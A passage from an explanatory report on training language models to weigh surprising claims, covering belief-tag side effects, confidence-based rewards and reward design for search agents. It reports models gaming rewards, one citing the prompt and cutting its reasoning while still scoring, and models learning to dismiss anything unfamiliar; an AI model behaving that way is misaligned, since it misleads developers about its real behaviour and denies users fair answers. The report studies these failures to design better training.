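Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the training had damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked it whether each of 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented counterparts, such as "orrenite", was real or fictional. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to "real". The middle row is an average over 25 models, each trained by the older method on one false fact.

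| Model | Real things | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on a single false fact | 96.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained to believe the tag | 95.8% | 11.6% |

Both methods made the models more likely to believe invented things unrelated to the training, though neither made them doubt real things. The tag limited this credulity but did not prevent it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

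As another side effect, the trained models' internal activity pointed less towards words such as "false" and "wrong" when they read false statements without the tag. The researchers measured this with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words of this kind. For untagged false statements in the instructions, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models, although nothing had marked these statements as something to believe. Inside the tag, it was almost zero. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same pattern, so a poor fit probably doesn't explain the drop.

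The spread also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. At the rate the researchers chose, belief in the false facts rose only when the tag was present. At two higher rates, it rose without the tag too. Developers who train for selective doubt should expect similar spillover and check whether the model has begun to doubt things outside the training examples.

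### Rewards for accurate confidence

Fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try many answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced a reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence, q:

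reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the subtracted term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A model that states 80 per cent confidence gets an average reward of 0.64, while one that states 99 per cent gets about 0.60. In general, if the chance of being right is p, stating p gives the highest expected reward, which is p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be right. It can't gain by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

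Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from some questions. The new reward cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy to 3 percentage points, from 37 with the ordinary reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model learned to state less confidence when evidence was missing. But the other paragraphs were irrelevant rather than misleading, so this test doesn't show whether the model would lower its confidence when a page was convincing but false.

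The squared penalty is also weak for very unlikely claims. Suppose the evidence gives the fuel-free unit a 3 per cent chance of working, and the model states 0.1 per cent. That error adds about 0.0008 to its expected loss, around a hundredth of what it would add by stating 50 per cent when the right figure was 80. Training would therefore do little to correct a model that treated every strange claim as practically impossible.

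A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, would help here. It would penalize the first error about two-fifths as much as the second. However, its penalties have no limit, so a few confident mistakes could dominate the training unless the developer capped the penalties.

### Rewards for search agents

A search agent can learn from the same kind of reward, but it also has to learn when to keep looking. Search-R1, released in 2025, is an early example. It can search Wikipedia any number of times, and training rewards it when its final answer matches the known one. That collection contains no planted false pages, so an agent seldom loses anything by accepting the first clear answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the same model searched less when several copies of a claim appeared, whether the claim was true or false.

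To teach an agent to check claims, a developer could add misleading pages to the collection it searches during training and leave the evidence against them where the agent can find it. *DRNoise* already uses collections like this, but for testing. The share of misleading pages would matter a great deal. Suppose each training task contains one article about a strange technology, and the agent has to say whether the technology works. It earns a reward of 1 for the right answer. It can also search for the test report, which always settles the question, but the extra searching reduces its reward by 0.1.

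| Share of articles that are false | Always accept | Always reject | Check the test report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The figures are average rewards. Checking is the best policy only if between 10 and 90 per cent of the articles are false. If fewer are false, the agent learns to believe articles without checking them, and if more are false, it learns to reject strange articles without reading them.

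### Why one-sided data teaches dismissal

Training examples for the bottom row are the easiest to collect. Fact-checkers publish long lists of debunked claims, and experimenters have produced thousands of convincing false documents, including the 5,933 that Zhu and colleagues kept. A developer could train a model on these and reward it for rejecting each one. The model could then earn full reward by learning that stories about free energy, miracle batteries and secret aircraft are false. Reading the evidence would take more work and occasionally lead to mistakes, so the training would favour a model that ignored it.

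Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't solve this. If every strange claim in training is false, a model can be perfectly calibrated on the training set by giving each one a probability of zero. It would score very well on any test drawn from the same data, but it would tell the mast manager that a real new battery is impossible.

The habit could also spread to other subjects. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They worry that training a model to always recommend professional help, even when this does not help the person, could teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A model rewarded for rejecting strange claims might likewise learn to reject anything unfamiliar. Google DeepMind's team found something like this when Gemini's doubts about the date passed to another version of the model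 through example answers.

Sutradhar and Roger faced the same problem in reverse. If their tag had always contained false facts, the model could have learned to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, so they also included documents about true facts. They reported no separate test of this step, so its contribution is unknown.

### Changing what the training rewards

The most direct remedy is to train on matched pairs of true and false strange claims, like those in the test proposed earlier. A model that rejects claims by topic would then be wrong half the time. Including only a few true claims is not enough, as the third row of the table shows. If one strange claim in 200 is true, which may be realistic for machines that need no fuel, a model that rejects everything still scores 0.995.

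But a model trained on equal numbers of true and false claims will assign probabilities as if half of all claims outside training were true too. It might then give the article about the fuel-free unit a probability of 86 per cent instead of 3. The developer could state the proportion of true claims in each training task and vary it, so that the model learns to combine the evidence with the prior instead of memorising one answer.

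Another remedy is to reward the agent for finding the primary record. A bonus of 0.15 for opening the test report and correctly stating what it measured would exceed the penalty for searching in the example above, so the agent would gain by checking no matter how many of the articles were false. The bonus should depend on pages the agent opened, since a model can invent a convincing study. The agent should also earn credit for accurately reporting that it searched and found no record, without treating that as proof that the claim is false.

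Models tend to find gaps in rewards like these. Sutradhar and Roger's first version gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. Belief reached 95 per cent, but on direct questions between 78 and 93 per cent of the answers that expressed belief cited the prompt, which was the habit the researchers wanted to remove. In another run, the model cut its written reasoning to almost nothing and still earned the reward. A research agent rewarded for opening test reports might likewise open a start-up's white paper and earn the reward without learning anything about who ran the test.

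If a model can only answer "true" or "false", it gets no credit for raising the probability it gives a claim from 3 to 23 per cent after learning that the magazine checked the story, because its answer is still "false". A score based on probabilities would reward that change. It would also reward a model for staying at 3 per cent after reading a reprint.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested |
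|---|---|
| Credibility labels in training | Tested on factual questions, with labels supplied |
| Training against repetition | Tested on one small model with invented facts |
| Rewards for accurate confidence | Tested on questions with missing evidence |
| True strange claims alongside false ones | True facts included in the tag study, but their effect not measured |
| Rewards for finding the primary record | Apparently untested as a training reward; prompts that ask for records have helped |
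| Stated and varied proportions of true claims | Apparently untested |

None of the tested remedies seems to have been tried on a mix of true and false surprising technology claims. A developer who tries them should test on whole fields left out of training, for example by training on batteries and engines and testing on medical devices. The test articles should also come from different writers than the training articles. Before the reward stage, Sutradhar and Roger's small Qwen model accepted about 78 per cent of new false facts from the generator that produced its training data, but only about 55 per cent of those from two public datasets. A model trained to doubt a generator's false articles could likewise do worse on false articles from a real magazine.
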